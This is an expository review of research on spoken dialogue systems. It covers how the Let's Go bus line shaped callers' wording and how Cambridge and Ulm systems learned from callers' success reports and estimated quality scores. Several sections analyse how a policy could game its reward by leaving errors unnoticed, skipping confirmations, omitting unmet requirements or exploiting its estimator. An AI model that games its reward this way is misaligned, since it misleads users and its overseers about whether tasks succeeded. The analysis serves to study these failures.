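A follow-up study, *Concept Form Adaptation in Human-Computer Dialog* (Stoyanchev and Stent, 2009), used transcripts to test whether callers would copy the way the system expressed a time. The test required callers to say the time twice, once before hearing the system's version and once after. Stoyanchev and Stent therefore programmed Let's Go to respond to a caller's departure time by deliberately asking the caller to confirm a different time that sounded similar. The caller then had to correct it.

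The system expressed its wrong time in one of three ways. The table shows how often callers used "a.m." or "p.m." in about 50 transcribed calls for each:

| System's way of giving the time | Before hearing it | First reply afterwards | All later replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ten p.m." | 25% | 49% | 63% |
| "Ten" | 30% | 21% | 21% |
| "Ten in the evening" | 24% | 29% | 37% |

Callers who heard "p.m." used such forms far more often for the rest of the call. This could help them, because "ten" alone might mean morning or night. But hardly anyone adopted "in the evening", perhaps because it is longer or because callers doubted that the system would recognise it.

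The influence was weaker when callers had already used a different form. Of those who then heard the system's form, 29% switched to it in their next reply, while 35% changed to something else. When the system happened to use the caller's own form, 82% kept it. Stoyanchev and Stent infer that a system could reinforce a convenient form by repeating it whenever a caller uses it.

They also suggest that the system could adapt too. If callers who hear "ten p.m." are likely to answer in the same form, the designer can adjust the recogniser to expect it. This would improve recognition without requiring callers to do anything more.

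### Choosing the words during the call

Parent and Eskenazi (2010), in *Lexical entrainment of real users in the let's go spoken dialog system*, looked for the same effect on a larger scale. They fitted a regression to a year of transcribed Let's Go calls and concluded that callers adapted their vocabulary to the system's. They then changed the system's vocabulary and compared the words callers used. Such a comparison is stronger evidence than the regression, since callers and the system might share words simply because the calls are about buses.

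In these experiments, a researcher chose the words callers would hear. *Automated two-way entrainment to improve spoken dialog system performance* (Lopes, Eskenazi and Trancoso, 2013) let the system choose them. The system first adopts the caller's terms. If a term seems to be causing trouble, it tries another that the caller may pick up. For example, if the recogniser keeps getting a caller's "timetable" wrong, the system might start saying "schedule".

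Lopes and colleagues tested the method in two systems. The estimated rate of failed dialogues fell by 10% and the average number of turns by 6%. Both are relative reductions, so a failure rate of 40 calls in 100 would fall to 36. The failure rate was estimated, which is weaker evidence than checking each call against what the caller wanted.

The first version chose its words by hand-written rules. *From rule-based to data-driven lexical entrainment models in spoken dialog systems* (Lopes, Eskenazi and Trancoso, 2015) instead uses a model trained on data. A good word is easy for the recogniser to handle and is one people would normally use in that context. In live tests, the recogniser made fewer word errors and the system correctly understood more of the facts callers gave.

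Of all the Let's Go work, this comes closest to a system that learns to shape its users. The design limits the risk to callers by keeping the caller's word unless it causes problems, and by proposing only words that sound normal. Training a system only to raise recognition accuracy would not enforce either limit, so the system could push every caller, including those it already understood, towards a few stilted phrases.

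### Whether callers gained

The best evidence that shaping helped callers comes from a change to the prompts Let's Go played when it failed to understand a caller. Raux and colleagues had noticed that callers often repeated the phrasing of example requests, but that general explanations did little. Callers also tended to interrupt after "Sorry, I didn't catch that" and miss the advice that followed. In early 2006, the team dropped the apology and the explanations, kept the examples, and added specific advice, such as to speak louder or use shorter sentences.

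The team compared three days of calls before the change with three days after it. The system correctly understood the caller's next reply after a failure 24.1% of the time, up from 19.8%, a significant rise. Completed calls rose from 49.7% to 55.2%, but this could be due to chance (p < .1). Because the team changed many prompts at once, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from callers copying the examples and how much from shorter prompts.

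Completed calls also did not always succeed. A call counted as complete once the system had enough information to look up a bus or to say that it didn't cover the route. When the team listened to a sample of calls, 79% of the completed ones had succeeded. Suppose a new prompt raises completion from 52 to 55 calls in 100, but the share of completed calls that succeed falls from 79% to 75%. About 41 calls in 100 would succeed with either prompt. This could happen if the new prompt gets more callers to name a place but the recogniser often picks the wrong one.

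Raux and colleagues reported no satisfaction ratings from callers, and neither did Stoyanchev and Stent in either of their papers, so we don't know whether callers preferred the directive questions or resented them. Zoltan-Ford did measure attitudes, and her results suggest that people tolerate restrictions on their wording but like a system better if it accepts their own.

None of these three Let's Go papers discusses whether callers consented. This seems a minor omission for most of the experiments, since companies reword their prompts without asking and a caller loses little by hearing "leave" instead of "leaving". The deliberate mistakes about the time are harder to defend. People trying to catch a real bus had to correct an error the researchers had introduced, and anyone who missed it risked getting the wrong timetable. The researchers might instead have studied how callers corrected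 the system's many genuine recognition errors, although collecting enough suitable calls would have taken longer.

The researchers also did not follow callers from one call to the next. Stoyanchev and Stent showed that a time format could persist until the end of a call or the start of a new query, and they planned to study how adaptation develops over time. Some people probably called repeatedly, since Raux and colleagues took a 10% rise in traffic between March 2005 and March 2006 as a possible sign of returning users. Levow's email users learned over many calls to drop phrases that failed, so regular bus passengers may have done the same.

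Learning a system's words helps callers only while the system stays the same. In June 2014, CMU announced that the transit authority would soon send after-hours calls to its own automated line, and that Let's Go would continue as an independent service. A passenger who had learned to speak to Let's Go and kept dialling the authority's number after hours would have reached a different system, which may have expected different words.

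## The Cambridge restaurant system: when users believe a failed task succeeded

The Let's Go team had to listen to recordings to find out how many completed calls had succeeded. Researchers at the University of Cambridge instead asked the callers and used their answers as the reward for a telephone restaurant guide. In one experiment, when the system had not completed the task, callers still said the call had succeeded 57% of the time.

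### Keeping several guesses open

Callers could search for a restaurant by food type, area and price range, then ask for its address, phone number or postcode. If the recogniser mistakes "Indian" for "Italian", a system that stores one value per item will search for Italian restaurants. A POMDP dialogue manager instead keeps a probability for every possible value. The policy then uses these probabilities, called the belief state, to choose each action (Gašić and Young, 2014, *Gaussian processes for POMDP-based dialogue manager optimisation*).

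After each reply, the system updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule. If the caller's goal stays the same during the call, the rule is

b′(*g*) ∝ P(*o* | *g*, *a*) × b(*g*)

Here b(*g*) is the old probability of goal *g*, *a* is what the system has just asked, and *o* is the recogniser's output for the user's answer.

Suppose the guide covers Italian, Indian and Chinese food, and a caller asks for Indian. The figures in this example are invented. The recogniser outputs "Italian", which it does for 60% of callers who want Italian food, 30% of those who want Indian and 10% of those who want Chinese. The system asks whether the caller wants Italian food and recognises the answer as "no". It recognises a "no" after 90% of wrong guesses and 10% of right ones.

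| | Indian | Italian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After "Italian" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| After "no" | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

For the last row, the system multiplies 0.30 by 0.9, 0.60 by 0.1 and 0.10 by 0.9, then divides each product by their total, 0.42. Indian food is now the most likely goal, although the recogniser has never output the word "Indian". A system that had stored only "Italian" would have to ask again.

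### Learning from live callers

The usual reward in this work was 20 points for a successful call, minus 1 point per turn, as in the first section's flight-booking example.

Because belief states consist of probabilities, a system rarely encounters the same one twice. Gašić and Young report that earlier methods needed between 100,000 and a million dialogues to train a policy, which was only feasible with a simulated user. They used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that applies evidence from one state to similar ones. If asking for confirmation works well when the probability of "Italian" is 0.60, it will probably work well at 0.62.

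A Gaussian process also estimates how uncertain each action's value is. The system can then draw a random value for each action from its estimated distribution and choose the action with the highest draw. This way it experiments mostly with actions that might be good, and callers encounter fewer bad ones.

In 2011, Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues used this method to train a policy from scratch on live calls (*On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction*). The callers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. A typical task was to find a pub that allowed children and had a TV, and get its address, phone number and postcode. At the end of the call, callers pressed 1 if they believed they had completed the task and 0 otherwise.

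That key press decided whether the system received the 20 points. Perceived success had been one of four terms in Walker's ELVIS formula, but here it was the only measure of success in the reward. After 680 calls, callers reported success about as often as with a policy trained on simulated users.

### Callers said "yes" more often than the system succeeded

A trial from the same year shows how far callers' answers could differ from what the system had done. In *Real user evaluation of spoken dialogue systems using Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Jurčíček, Keizer and colleagues compared crowdsourced callers with people recruited in Cambridge. Both groups used three versions of the system and answered the question "Did you find all the information you were looking for?"

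The researchers calculated objective success in two ways. The first checked whether the system had offered a suitable venue and given all the details in the assigned task. The second used transcripts to infer what the caller had actually asked for, so the system did not lose credit if the caller forgot to ask for the postcode.

| Callers | Version | Calls | Said "yes" | Assigned goal met | Inferred goal met |
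|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdsourced | Several recognition guesses, template wording | 403 | 64.3% | 28.8% | 44.8% |
| Crowdsourced | One guess, template wording | 390 | 67.4% | 36.7% | 51.5% |
| Crowdsourced | Several guesses, learned wording | 130 | 56.2% | 37.7% | 55.9% |
| Cambridge | Several guesses, template wording | 199 | 65.3% | 46.7% | 42.0% |
| Cambridge | One guess, template wording | 108 | 62.0% | 38.9% | 42.5% |
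| Cambridge | Several guesses, learned wording | 101 | 60.4% | 49.5% | 55.7% |

Across the three versions, nearly two-thirds of callers in each group said "yes", but the system had met the inferred goal in about 49% of the crowdsourced calls and 46% of the Cambridge calls. Forgotten requests can't explain this gap, because the inferred goal includes only what callers remembered to ask for. Carelessness among anonymous workers doesn't fully explain it either, since the gap also appeared among the Cambridge callers, whose trial was more controlled.

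Jurčíček and colleagues also inspected 30 calls that callers had rated. All the calls rated as failures had failed, but many of those rated successful should also have counted as failures. The researchers concluded that callers were "overly optimistic" and reported a failure only if something had gone seriously wrong.

In both groups, the version with learned wording met the inferred goal most often but had the lowest share of "yes" answers. Most of the differences in "yes" answers are small enough to be due to chance, but a designer who chose by those answers would still have rejected the version with learned wording.

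### Why callers misjudge their calls

Some callers forget part of the task. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a caller who had to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address. The caller asked only for the phone number, received it and reported success. The objective measure counted the dialogue as a failure because the system had not mentioned the address. The caller's report is reasonable, since the system did everything the caller asked.

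Su, Gašić and Young (2018) write in *Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation* that paid callers worry that their answers will affect what they earn. Unpaid callers might say "yes" out of politeness. Someone who doesn't intend to eat at the restaurant also has little reason to check whether it is in the right part of town.

Callers who do want to check can rely only on the system's replies. They can't see the database or the belief state, so they may not know that the system has misheard them unless it repeats what it heard.

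Gašić and colleagues' 2011 results suggest that mistakes are harder to notice when the system otherwise behaves sensibly. They compared the new policy with one that chose at random and one trained on a simulated user:

| | Random policy | Learning from live callers | Trained on simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 114 | 2,960 | 466 |
| Callers reporting success | 36.3% | 76.9% | 85.7% |
| Tasks fully completed | 17.7% | 53.8% | 63.7% |
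| "Yes" after a completed task | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| "Yes" after an uncompleted task | 26% | 57% | 68% |

In one call from early in the training, the system failed obviously. The caller asked whether a pub allowed children, and the system replied with the pub's phone number. It later asked the caller to confirm a search for a French restaurant. Gašić and colleagues write that once the policy behaved more rationally, callers found it harder to tell success from failure and tended to report success.

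The kind of failure may also have changed. A random policy often fails to find any suitable venue, while a trained one may find the right pub and leave out only the postcode, perhaps because the caller never asked for it. Callers would then say "yes" after a larger share of failures, even if they were just as good at spotting each kind. The published figures don't separate these explanations.

### What a false "yes" teaches

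We can use the rates for the policy that learned from live callers to estimate how often each combination of answer and outcome occurred. The rewards below are for a seven-turn call.

| | Caller says "yes" | Caller says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| **Task completed** | 51% of calls, reward 13: the policy learns to repeat what worked | 3% of calls, reward −7: the policy learns to avoid what worked |
| **Task not completed** | 26% of calls, reward 13: the policy learns to repeat what failed | 20% of calls, reward −7: the policy learns to avoid what failed |

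About a third of all "yes" answers were therefore false.

False answers also reduce how much reward the system gains by completing the task. With an accurate reward, it gains 20 points, the same as for saving 20 turns. When the reward depends on users' key presses, the system gets the 20 points after 94% of completed tasks and 57% of uncompleted ones, so completing the task gains it an average of only 20 × (0.94 − 0.57) = 7.4 points. At the rates for the policy trained on simulated users, the gain would be 5.2 points.

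This can change which action is best. Suppose a system has probably identified the area a caller wants. It would complete 70% of tasks in seven turns if it named a restaurant at once, and 80% in eight turns if it first asked the caller to confirm the area.

| | Tasks completed | Turns | Reward from the true outcome | Reward from the caller's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a restaurant at once | 70% | 7 | 7.0 | 9.6 |
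| Confirm the area first | 80% | 8 | 8.0 | 9.3 |

(The last column uses the 94% and 57% from the experiment. The other figures are invented.)

Unlike a system trained on true outcomes, one trained on callers' answers would not confirm, so it would complete fewer tasks even though it had correctly maximised its reward.

### Training only on answers that match the record

In a test with a simulated user, Gašić and colleagues found that making 30% of the rewards wrong did far more harm than adding errors to as much as half of the user's input. They then trained one policy on 1,952 of the recorded live calls and another on only the 1,362 of those in which the caller's answer agreed with the objective result. The second policy did better when they tested both on a simulated user, even though it was trained on fewer calls. Because the simulated user's goal was known, this is good evidence that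 callers' false answers harm the service itself.

In *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction* (2013), Gašić, Breslin and colleagues applied this agreement filter while the system was learning. The system learned from the 1,081 of 1,274 live calls that passed the filter. The reward rose without the fluctuations of the 2011 experiment. The resulting policy had a success rate of 96.8%, compared with 93.5% for the better of two policies trained on simulated users. But these rates appear to come from callers' own answers, so they don't show how many callers got the right restaurant.

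Researchers kept callers' answers in the filter because callers did not always follow the task exactly, and the record could then show a failure even when the system had provided everything they asked for. *Learning from Real Users* (Su, Vandyke and colleagues, 2015) reports that callers failed to follow the task exactly in at least 20% of cases.

The filter removes calls with a false "yes", so they earn neither a reward nor a penalty. Suppose that policy A completes 40 of 100 tasks and gets a false "yes" for another 40, while callers notice the remaining 20 failures. Policy B completes 55 and gets a false "yes" for 5, and callers notice the other 40 failures. After filtering, A has succeeded in 40 of 60 calls (67%) and B in 55 of 95 (58%). A looks better because the filter removed the 40 failures that its callers didn't notice.

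Filtering also wastes calls. In the 2015 experiment, the researchers needed about 850 calls to get 500 they could use. The extra calls are affordable with crowdsourced callers, whom Jurčíček and colleagues had paid only $0.20 per call. *Continuously Learning Neural Dialogue Management* (2016) describes using the same filter to train a neural-network policy on 200 live dialogues. But a public service can't use the filter, because it has no assigned task to compare with the caller's answer.

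### Estimating success without asking

Su and colleagues' 2015 solution was a neural network that estimates whether a call succeeded. For each turn, it takes in the caller's most likely type of utterance, the system's belief state and action, and the turn number. At the end of the call, it outputs either success or failure, which replaces the caller's answer in the reward.

The researchers trained the network on dialogues with simulated users, whose goals they knew. A simulated user asks for everything in its goal, so the system meets the goal exactly when it provides what the user asked for. The researchers hoped the network would learn to recognise when this had happened, so that they could use it to judge calls from people whose goals nobody had recorded.

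Also in simulation, the networks classified over 93% of test dialogues correctly after training on 18,000 dialogues. The researchers then used one of them to train policies on 500 live calls each. In a later test, 89.5% of callers reported success with these policies, compared with 84.9% for policies trained with the agreement filter. The difference could be due to chance, but the new method used every call for training.

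This reward no longer uses the caller's opinion as an input, so a caller who wrongly believes that a call succeeded can't directly raise it. But the network receives only the system's interpretation of the caller's words. If the recogniser confidently turns "Indian" into "Italian" and the caller accepts the restaurant without objecting, the input may look the same as for a successful search for Italian food. A policy could therefore still gain reward by keeping its mistakes unnoticed.

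Simulated callers add to this problem. Su, Gašić and Young found that most failed simulated dialogues ran to the 30-turn limit, while real callers gave up as soon as they lost patience. A network trained on the simulated dialogues may therefore learn to associate short calls with success. To train such a network, a company would also need to build a simulator for its service or have people label about a thousand calls.

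### Asking only when in doubt

The 2016 system learned to estimate success from live callers while it was learning the policy. A neural network, trained on 8,565 earlier calls without success labels, condensed each call into 64 numbers. A Gaussian process then estimated the probability of success by comparing the call with earlier ones that callers had rated. If the probability was between 15% and 85%, the system asked the caller. Otherwise it used its own estimate. (It asked more often during the first 50 calls, when it had few ratings to learn from.)

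Su and colleagues trained three policies for each of four reward methods and compared how many callers reported success:

| How the system decided that a call had succeeded | "Yes" answers, calls 400–500 | "Yes" answers, calls 500–850 | What the method requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller's answer | 90.7% | 87.1% | An answer after every call |
| Caller's answer, if it matched the record | 85.0% | not continued | An answer after every call and a known goal |
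| Network trained on simulated users | 89.0% | not continued | A simulator or labelled calls |
| Estimate, asking only when uncertain | 91.7% | 90.9% | About 150 answers per policy |

In calls 500 to 850, the new method did significantly better than using every caller's answer, with less than a fifth as many questions. This is an advantage for a public service, since many callers hang up as soon as they have what they need.

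The comparison still relies on callers' answers, which the researchers had found unreliable. In 2015, Su and colleagues had explained that they left out objective success because callers strayed from their tasks. The inferred goals from the 2011 trial would have largely avoided this problem. Without them, we can't tell whether the agreement filter came last because it produced a worse policy or because its policy left fewer callers mistakenly believing they had succeeded.

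The estimator was also bad at recognising failures. In 2,096 training calls, the system was confident enough to use its own estimate. Callers rated 204 of these as failures, but the estimator identified only 52% of them. The policy therefore received the full 20 points for the other 98 or so.

Su and colleagues included a noise term in the estimator so that one odd answer would not outweigh the answers from many similar calls. This helps with occasional careless mistakes, but not with a mistake that most callers make. At the rate found in 2011, 57% of callers whose task had failed would say "yes", and the estimator, by averaging their answers, would predict that such calls usually succeed.

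### Could a policy learn to produce false "yes" answers?

These policies had few ways to mislead callers. The 2011 policy chose among eleven basic actions and the 2016 policy among twenty, but fixed templates supplied the wording, so neither could learn to sound more certain. A policy that also chose its wording could learn to do this if callers were less likely to question a confident recommendation.

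But a policy with only a few actions can learn not to ask callers for confirmation. As in the example of the unconfirmed area, this saves a turn but takes away a chance for callers to notice the mistake.

A reply can also leave out one of the caller's requirements. In a 2016 call that Su and colleagues reproduce, the caller asked for an expensive restaurant in the south of the city. The system recommended a burger restaurant and mentioned only that it was expensive. When the caller asked for something else, the system confirmed the area and found a restaurant in the south. If the caller had accepted the first suggestion, they would not have known from the reply whether it was in the right area. Nothing indicates that the policy had learned to omit the area, but rewarding a system for a "yes" would do little to discourage it from omitting a requirement it had failed to meet.

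The experiments do not show that any policy learned to mislead callers. The policy trained on simulated users had the highest rate of false "yes" answers, 68%, although it had never received a reward for a real caller's answer. False answers increased with this policy as a by-product of its more sensible behaviour. But because the rate depends on the policy, training on callers' answers could favour policies that raise it.

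In the 2011 experiment, callers may have become more likely to report success on failed tasks as training went on. Their reports rose and fell with the objective results until around call 1,500, when the two began to diverge. Speech recognition was also worse later in the experiment, which complicates the comparison. Gašić and colleagues could have tested whether false reports of success became more common, but they published only one rate for all 2,960 calls.

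They treated the problem mainly as noise in the reward. They wrote that reinforcement learning can in theory cope with inaccurate rewards if it has enough data, because it needs only the expected reward. But false "yes" answers raise the expected reward for failed dialogues, so more data would only make the system's estimate converge on the wrong value. Gašić and colleagues recognised that the noise might change during training and proposed adjusting for it. Neither they nor Su and colleagues discuss the possibility that a policy could learn to cause these errors because they increase its reward.

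For future systems, Gašić and colleagues suggested detecting callers' emotions or observing what they did next, such as making a reservation. With either method, the system wouldn't have to ask callers a question, but a caller who wrongly believes that a restaurant is in the south may sound pleased and book a table. The system would need data on what happened after the caller discovered the mistake, such as whether they cancelled the booking.

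## Interaction quality: expert ratings as a reward

The reward in the Cambridge experiments depended on callers, who often thought a failed call had succeeded. Meanwhile, to avoid relying on callers' opinions, researchers at Ulm University in Germany had other people listen to recorded calls and rate them turn by turn. They named the resulting score interaction quality. Ultes, who moved from Ulm to Cambridge, later trained dialogue policies with colleagues there, using a program's estimate of this score as the reward. The estimated scores rose in almost every test. Success rates were often about the same as with a reward for task success, but fell in some tests.

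### Why experts replaced callers

Schmitt, Schatz and Minker (2011), in *Modeling and Predicting Quality in Spoken Human-Computer Interaction*, wanted a score for every point in a call, so that a system could change its approach or bring in a human operator when a call was going badly. PARADISE gives only one score per call. Callers can't easily provide scores throughout a call, because someone trying to catch a bus won't stop to rate every reply, and laboratory participants who are willing to do so aren't making a real trip.

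The researchers also thought that callers' ratings varied too much to train a general model. Some callers may dislike the synthetic voice or talking to machines at all. The researchers expected experts to ignore such things and judge only how the dialogue went. They stopped calling the scores user satisfaction because the scores no longer came from users.

The "experts" were three advanced students of computer science and engineering. They rated 200 calls to Let's Go, the Pittsburgh bus information line, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). The calls contained 4,885 exchanges, each consisting of a system turn and usually a reply from the caller. Under the guidelines, every call started at 5, and the score normally changed by no more than one point per exchange.

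In one low-scoring call, the caller wanted to take the 28X bus to the airport the next morning. The Let's Go system asked three times whether the caller was leaving at 11 p.m. Much later, it looked up a trip and said that "AIRPORT and AIRPORT are both the same stop".

### How far experts and callers agree

The three raters often disagreed, and in 21% of exchanges each gave a different score. Kappa, the chance-corrected measure of agreement that PARADISE uses for task success, averaged only 0.31. But the raters mostly agreed on which exchanges were better, with a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean identical orderings. Schmitt and colleagues used the median of the three scores as the final score.

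*On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Ultes, Schmitt and Minker, 2013) compares expert and user ratings of 128 laboratory calls to a Let's Go system. The 38 callers rated each exchange, and experts rated the same exchanges. The rank correlation between user and expert ratings was 0.66. Weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.5.

Some of this agreement comes from the rating procedure, because users and experts both started every call at 5. Their ratings would therefore fall together in any call that went wrong. The comparison also covers all exchanges, whereas a reward at the end of a call uses only the last score, and the study doesn't show how well users and experts agree on that score.

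The researchers then tested whether a program trained on experts' scores could predict users' ratings. The table shows results for the method that best predicted users' ratings when trained on those ratings. Recall is the share of exchanges at each of the five ratings that the program gets exactly right, averaged across the ratings, so guessing would give 0.20.

| Training data | Recall for users' ratings | Rank correlation with users' ratings |
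|---|---|---|
| Users' ratings | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Experts' scores | 0.34 | 0.59 |

The program trained on experts' scores predicted the exact rating much less accurately, but it ranked the exchanges almost as well. Ranking probably matters more for a reward, because training improves a policy by comparing better calls with worse ones.

Ultes and colleagues concluded that experts' ratings were generally similar enough to users' to replace them, and were cheaper to collect. The substitution is reasonable for detecting that a call is going badly, but it is harder to justify when the ratings serve as a reward. The two groups rated calls to a system that nobody had trained to raise either group's ratings. By Goodhart's law, their agreement could weaken once a policy learns to raise the experts' ratings.

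### Estimating the score from the log

Three students can't listen to every call, so a program has to estimate the score. *Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning* (Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) estimated it with a support vector machine, a standard classification method, trained on the 200 Let's Go calls.

The estimator uses 16 features. Some describe the current exchange:

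- whether the recogniser understood the caller, and how confident it was
- whether the system repeated its previous question
- whether the system was asking a question, making a statement or confirming something

The others are counts, rates and averages over the last three exchanges or the whole call, such as the number of rejections.

The researchers deliberately left out of these features any information about what the caller wanted or what the system found. An estimator that uses no bus-specific information can also score calls about restaurants or laptops. The Cambridge success estimators, by contrast, used the system's belief state, which depends on the kind of information callers ask for.

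Earlier work in Ulm had also tried a PARADISE-style linear formula, in which more system turns raised the predicted score and more user turns lowered it. Schmitt and colleagues took such contradictions as a sign that the relationship was not linear. But system and user turns increase almost in step, and Hajdinjak and Mihelič had warned that closely related measures give unstable weights, which could also explain the contradiction. Either way, the support vector machine was more accurate, with a recall of 0.63 compared with 0.46 for the linear formula.

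Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues reported a recall of 0.55 for the 16-feature estimator, compared with 0.69 for human raters. The estimator's score was within one point of the experts' score 89% of the time.

These figures were too favourable. In *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs and the Impact on Dialogue Policy Learning*, Ultes (2019) pointed out that researchers had tested such estimators by dividing exchanges between training and test data at random, so exchange 11 of a call could be in the training data and exchange 12 in the test data. Neighbouring exchanges usually have similar scores, so an estimator could do well by memorising calls. When Ultes rebuilt the estimator and kept each call entirely in one set, its recall was 0.44, and its estimates were within one point 86% of the time. The reward used to train the 2017 policies was therefore less accurate than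 the researchers had thought.

### When a failed call earns more than a successful one

The estimated score at the end of a call, *iq*, determines the reward for a call of *T* turns:

R = −T + 5(*iq* − 1)

The success reward from the earlier Cambridge work is R = −T + 20 for a completed task and R = −T for a failed one, so the top quality score of 5 is worth the same 20 points as success. Each point of quality is worth as much as saving five turns.

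The two rewards can rank the same two calls in opposite order. In an invented example, a recogniser mistakes "Indian" for "Italian" with high confidence, and the caller accepts the restaurant without noticing the error. Another caller has to repeat several answers but gets the right restaurant.

| | Turns | Estimated quality | Quality reward | Success reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth call that fails | 6 | 4 | −6 + 15 = 9 | −6 |
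| Awkward call that succeeds | 10 | 2 | −10 + 5 = −5 | −10 + 20 = 10 |

In *Quality-adaptive Spoken Dialogue Initiative Selection And Implications On Reward Modelling*, Ultes, Kraus and colleagues (2015) simulated 5,000 calls to a bus information system for each of five ways of deciding who leads the call. One version used the estimated interaction quality, asking open questions when the score was 5 and more directive ones as it fell. It completed 54% of calls, compared with 29% for the best version that never switched. A version that switched at random completed 50%, so most of the gain came from varying the questions rather than from using the score to choose them.

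In these simulations, about 14% of the calls with a final score of 4 or 5 had failed, and nearly a fifth of the successful calls scored only 2. A high score was therefore a fairly good sign of success, but a middling score gave little indication of whether the call had succeeded.

The researchers suggested counting a score of 4 or 5 as a success and a score of 1 as a failure, leaving out the calls in between. This would discard 36% of the calls and still count 4.7% of failed calls as successes. They wrote that the effect of these errors on the learned policy was "unclear".

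### Higher scores, and sometimes fewer completed tasks

Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues did not use these cut-offs. They trained policies with the full five-point reward on simulated users looking for restaurants, hotels, laptops or televisions. They also varied how often the system misunderstood the user, with error rates of 0%, 15% and 30%. For each combination, they compared the quality reward with the success reward. These are some of the results:

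| Service and error rate | Success, success reward | Success, quality reward | Estimated quality, success reward | Estimated quality, quality reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge restaurants, 0% | 98% | 98% | 3.88 | 3.96 |
| Cambridge restaurants, 30% | 84% | 76% | 3.34 | 3.46 |
| Cambridge hotels, 15% | 79% | 66% | 2.69 | 3.21 |
| San Francisco restaurants, 15% | 58% | 65% | 2.50 | 3.25 |
| Laptops, 0% | 85% | 89% | 2.68 | 3.11 |
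| Televisions, 15% | 85% | 78% | 2.85 | 3.44 |

In all 18 comparisons, the quality reward led to higher estimated quality than the success reward. The success rate was lower in 13, higher in 3 and the same in 2. On average, it was about 75% with the success reward and 73% with the quality reward. Only four of the differences in success rate were statistically significant, and all four were drops.

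Success fell most for Cambridge hotels at a 15% error rate. If we put the averages into the two formulas, the policy trained for success gets 8.5 points from the success reward and 1.2 from the quality reward. The policy trained for quality gets 6.7 and 4.5. Each policy did better on the reward it was trained for, so the fall in success doesn't look like a failure to learn. The policy trained for quality had learned to make calls shorter and smoother, but fewer people got the right hotel.

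The calls in that test were 0.7 turns shorter on average, possibly because the policy confirmed less, as in the earlier example of the unconfirmed restaurant area. The researchers do not report which actions it chose. They suggest that a policy has to focus more on success when there are many errors, and that differences between bus calls and the new services made the estimator less suitable. For future work, they propose a reward that combines success and satisfaction.

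Ultes repeated the simulations in 2019 with slightly different settings and without the televisions. He compared the success reward with the old estimator and with a new one, a recurrent network that learns how earlier exchanges affect the score. For Cambridge hotels at a 15% error rate, success was 96% with the success reward, 89% with the old estimator and 93% with the new one. This time the estimated quality did not rise, and calls with the old estimator were a turn longer. The 2017 trade-off between success and quality may therefore depend on the settings or on chance.

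The success rate was higher with the new estimator than with the success reward in 7 of 15 tests, lower in 7 and the same in 1. Both of the significant differences were drops, but one was only from 100% to 99%.

Ultes, Miehle and Minker, in *On the Applicability of a User Satisfaction-based Reward for Dialogue Policy Learning*, found a larger difference in favour of the quality reward. They simulated bus calls like those used to train the estimator, and gave 20 points for a final quality score of at least 4. Policies trained on this reward completed 56% of tasks, compared with 45% for policies trained on task success. With only five policies for each reward, the difference was not significant.

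### Scoring a policy with its own reward

The same estimator supplied both the reward and the estimated quality in these comparisons. A rise in estimated quality shows that the policy learned to raise the estimate, but not that an expert would have rated the calls more highly, because a policy that exploited the estimator's mistakes would also raise the estimate.

Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues acknowledge that the result is natural, since only one of the policies was trained to raise the score. They still present the higher estimated satisfaction as one of the method's main benefits.

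In 2019, Ultes scored each policy with the estimator used to train it, although he had two estimators and could have scored each policy with the other one. Swapping them would have been only a partial check, because both had learned from the same 200 calls and could share the same mistakes. A better test would be to have people rate a sample of the new calls without knowing which policy had produced them.

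The 2017 trial with live callers provides some independent evidence. People recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk called the Cambridge restaurant guide, and the researchers trained two policies with each of three rewards:

- **Task success**, using only calls in which the caller's answer agreed with the record.
- **Estimated quality**, with the formula above.
- **The caller's own satisfaction**, on a six-point scale, with the rating in place of *iq* in the formula.

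Success rates were about the same for all three. Callers were slightly more satisfied with the policies trained on estimated quality than with those trained on success. This is the best evidence for the quality reward, because callers' ratings played no part in that reward. But the researchers report no significance test, and with two policies per reward the difference could easily be due to chance.

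Policies trained on callers' own ratings also got slightly higher ratings. The researchers conclude that using satisfaction directly as the reward is viable for a task like this one. Satisfaction is the only one of the three rewards that a policy could raise just by making callers easier to please. These policies, like the earlier Cambridge ones, had few ways to do this. The researchers did not test whether callers' standards had changed.

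They did notice that training on estimated quality made the system repeat itself less, which they linked to the feature for repeated questions. In a call they reproduce, however, the system asked whether the caller wanted an international restaurant, asked about the price, and then asked about the international restaurant again. This repetition did not count because the feature covers only questions identical to the one immediately before. The call's estimated quality was 4.

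This call shows how a policy could improve the score without making calls less repetitive for the caller, though one call isn't enough to establish that the policy had learned to put another question in between.

### Opinions no longer count, but speech does

When the reward comes from expert ratings, a system gains nothing by changing what callers think of it. A quality estimator has no feature for users' expectations, so the warning in the invented music-player example would only add a turn and lower the reward. Improving callers' mood wouldn't help either, since Schmitt and colleagues found that even hand-labelled information about callers' anger barely improved predictions of interaction quality.

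The disadvantage is that callers can't correct the score. If a caller discovers that the system gave them the wrong bus, their anger has no effect on the reward unless it changes the recognition results or the number of turns.

Changing how callers speak can still raise the reward, because many of the features depend on recognition. In the airport call, Let's Go twice asked the caller to use shorter answers. A caller who does so is likely to be easier to recognise, which raises the confidence scores and reduces rejections. The estimated quality then rises even if the system looks up the wrong trip.

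The rating guidelines let raters increase the score by up to two points in one turn, twice the usual limit, if a caller changed their approach and got the desired result. The stated reason was that "the user realizes that he caused the poor Interaction Quality by himself". Blaming the caller seems unfair in many cases, since a system that can't understand an ordinary sentence is at least partly at fault.

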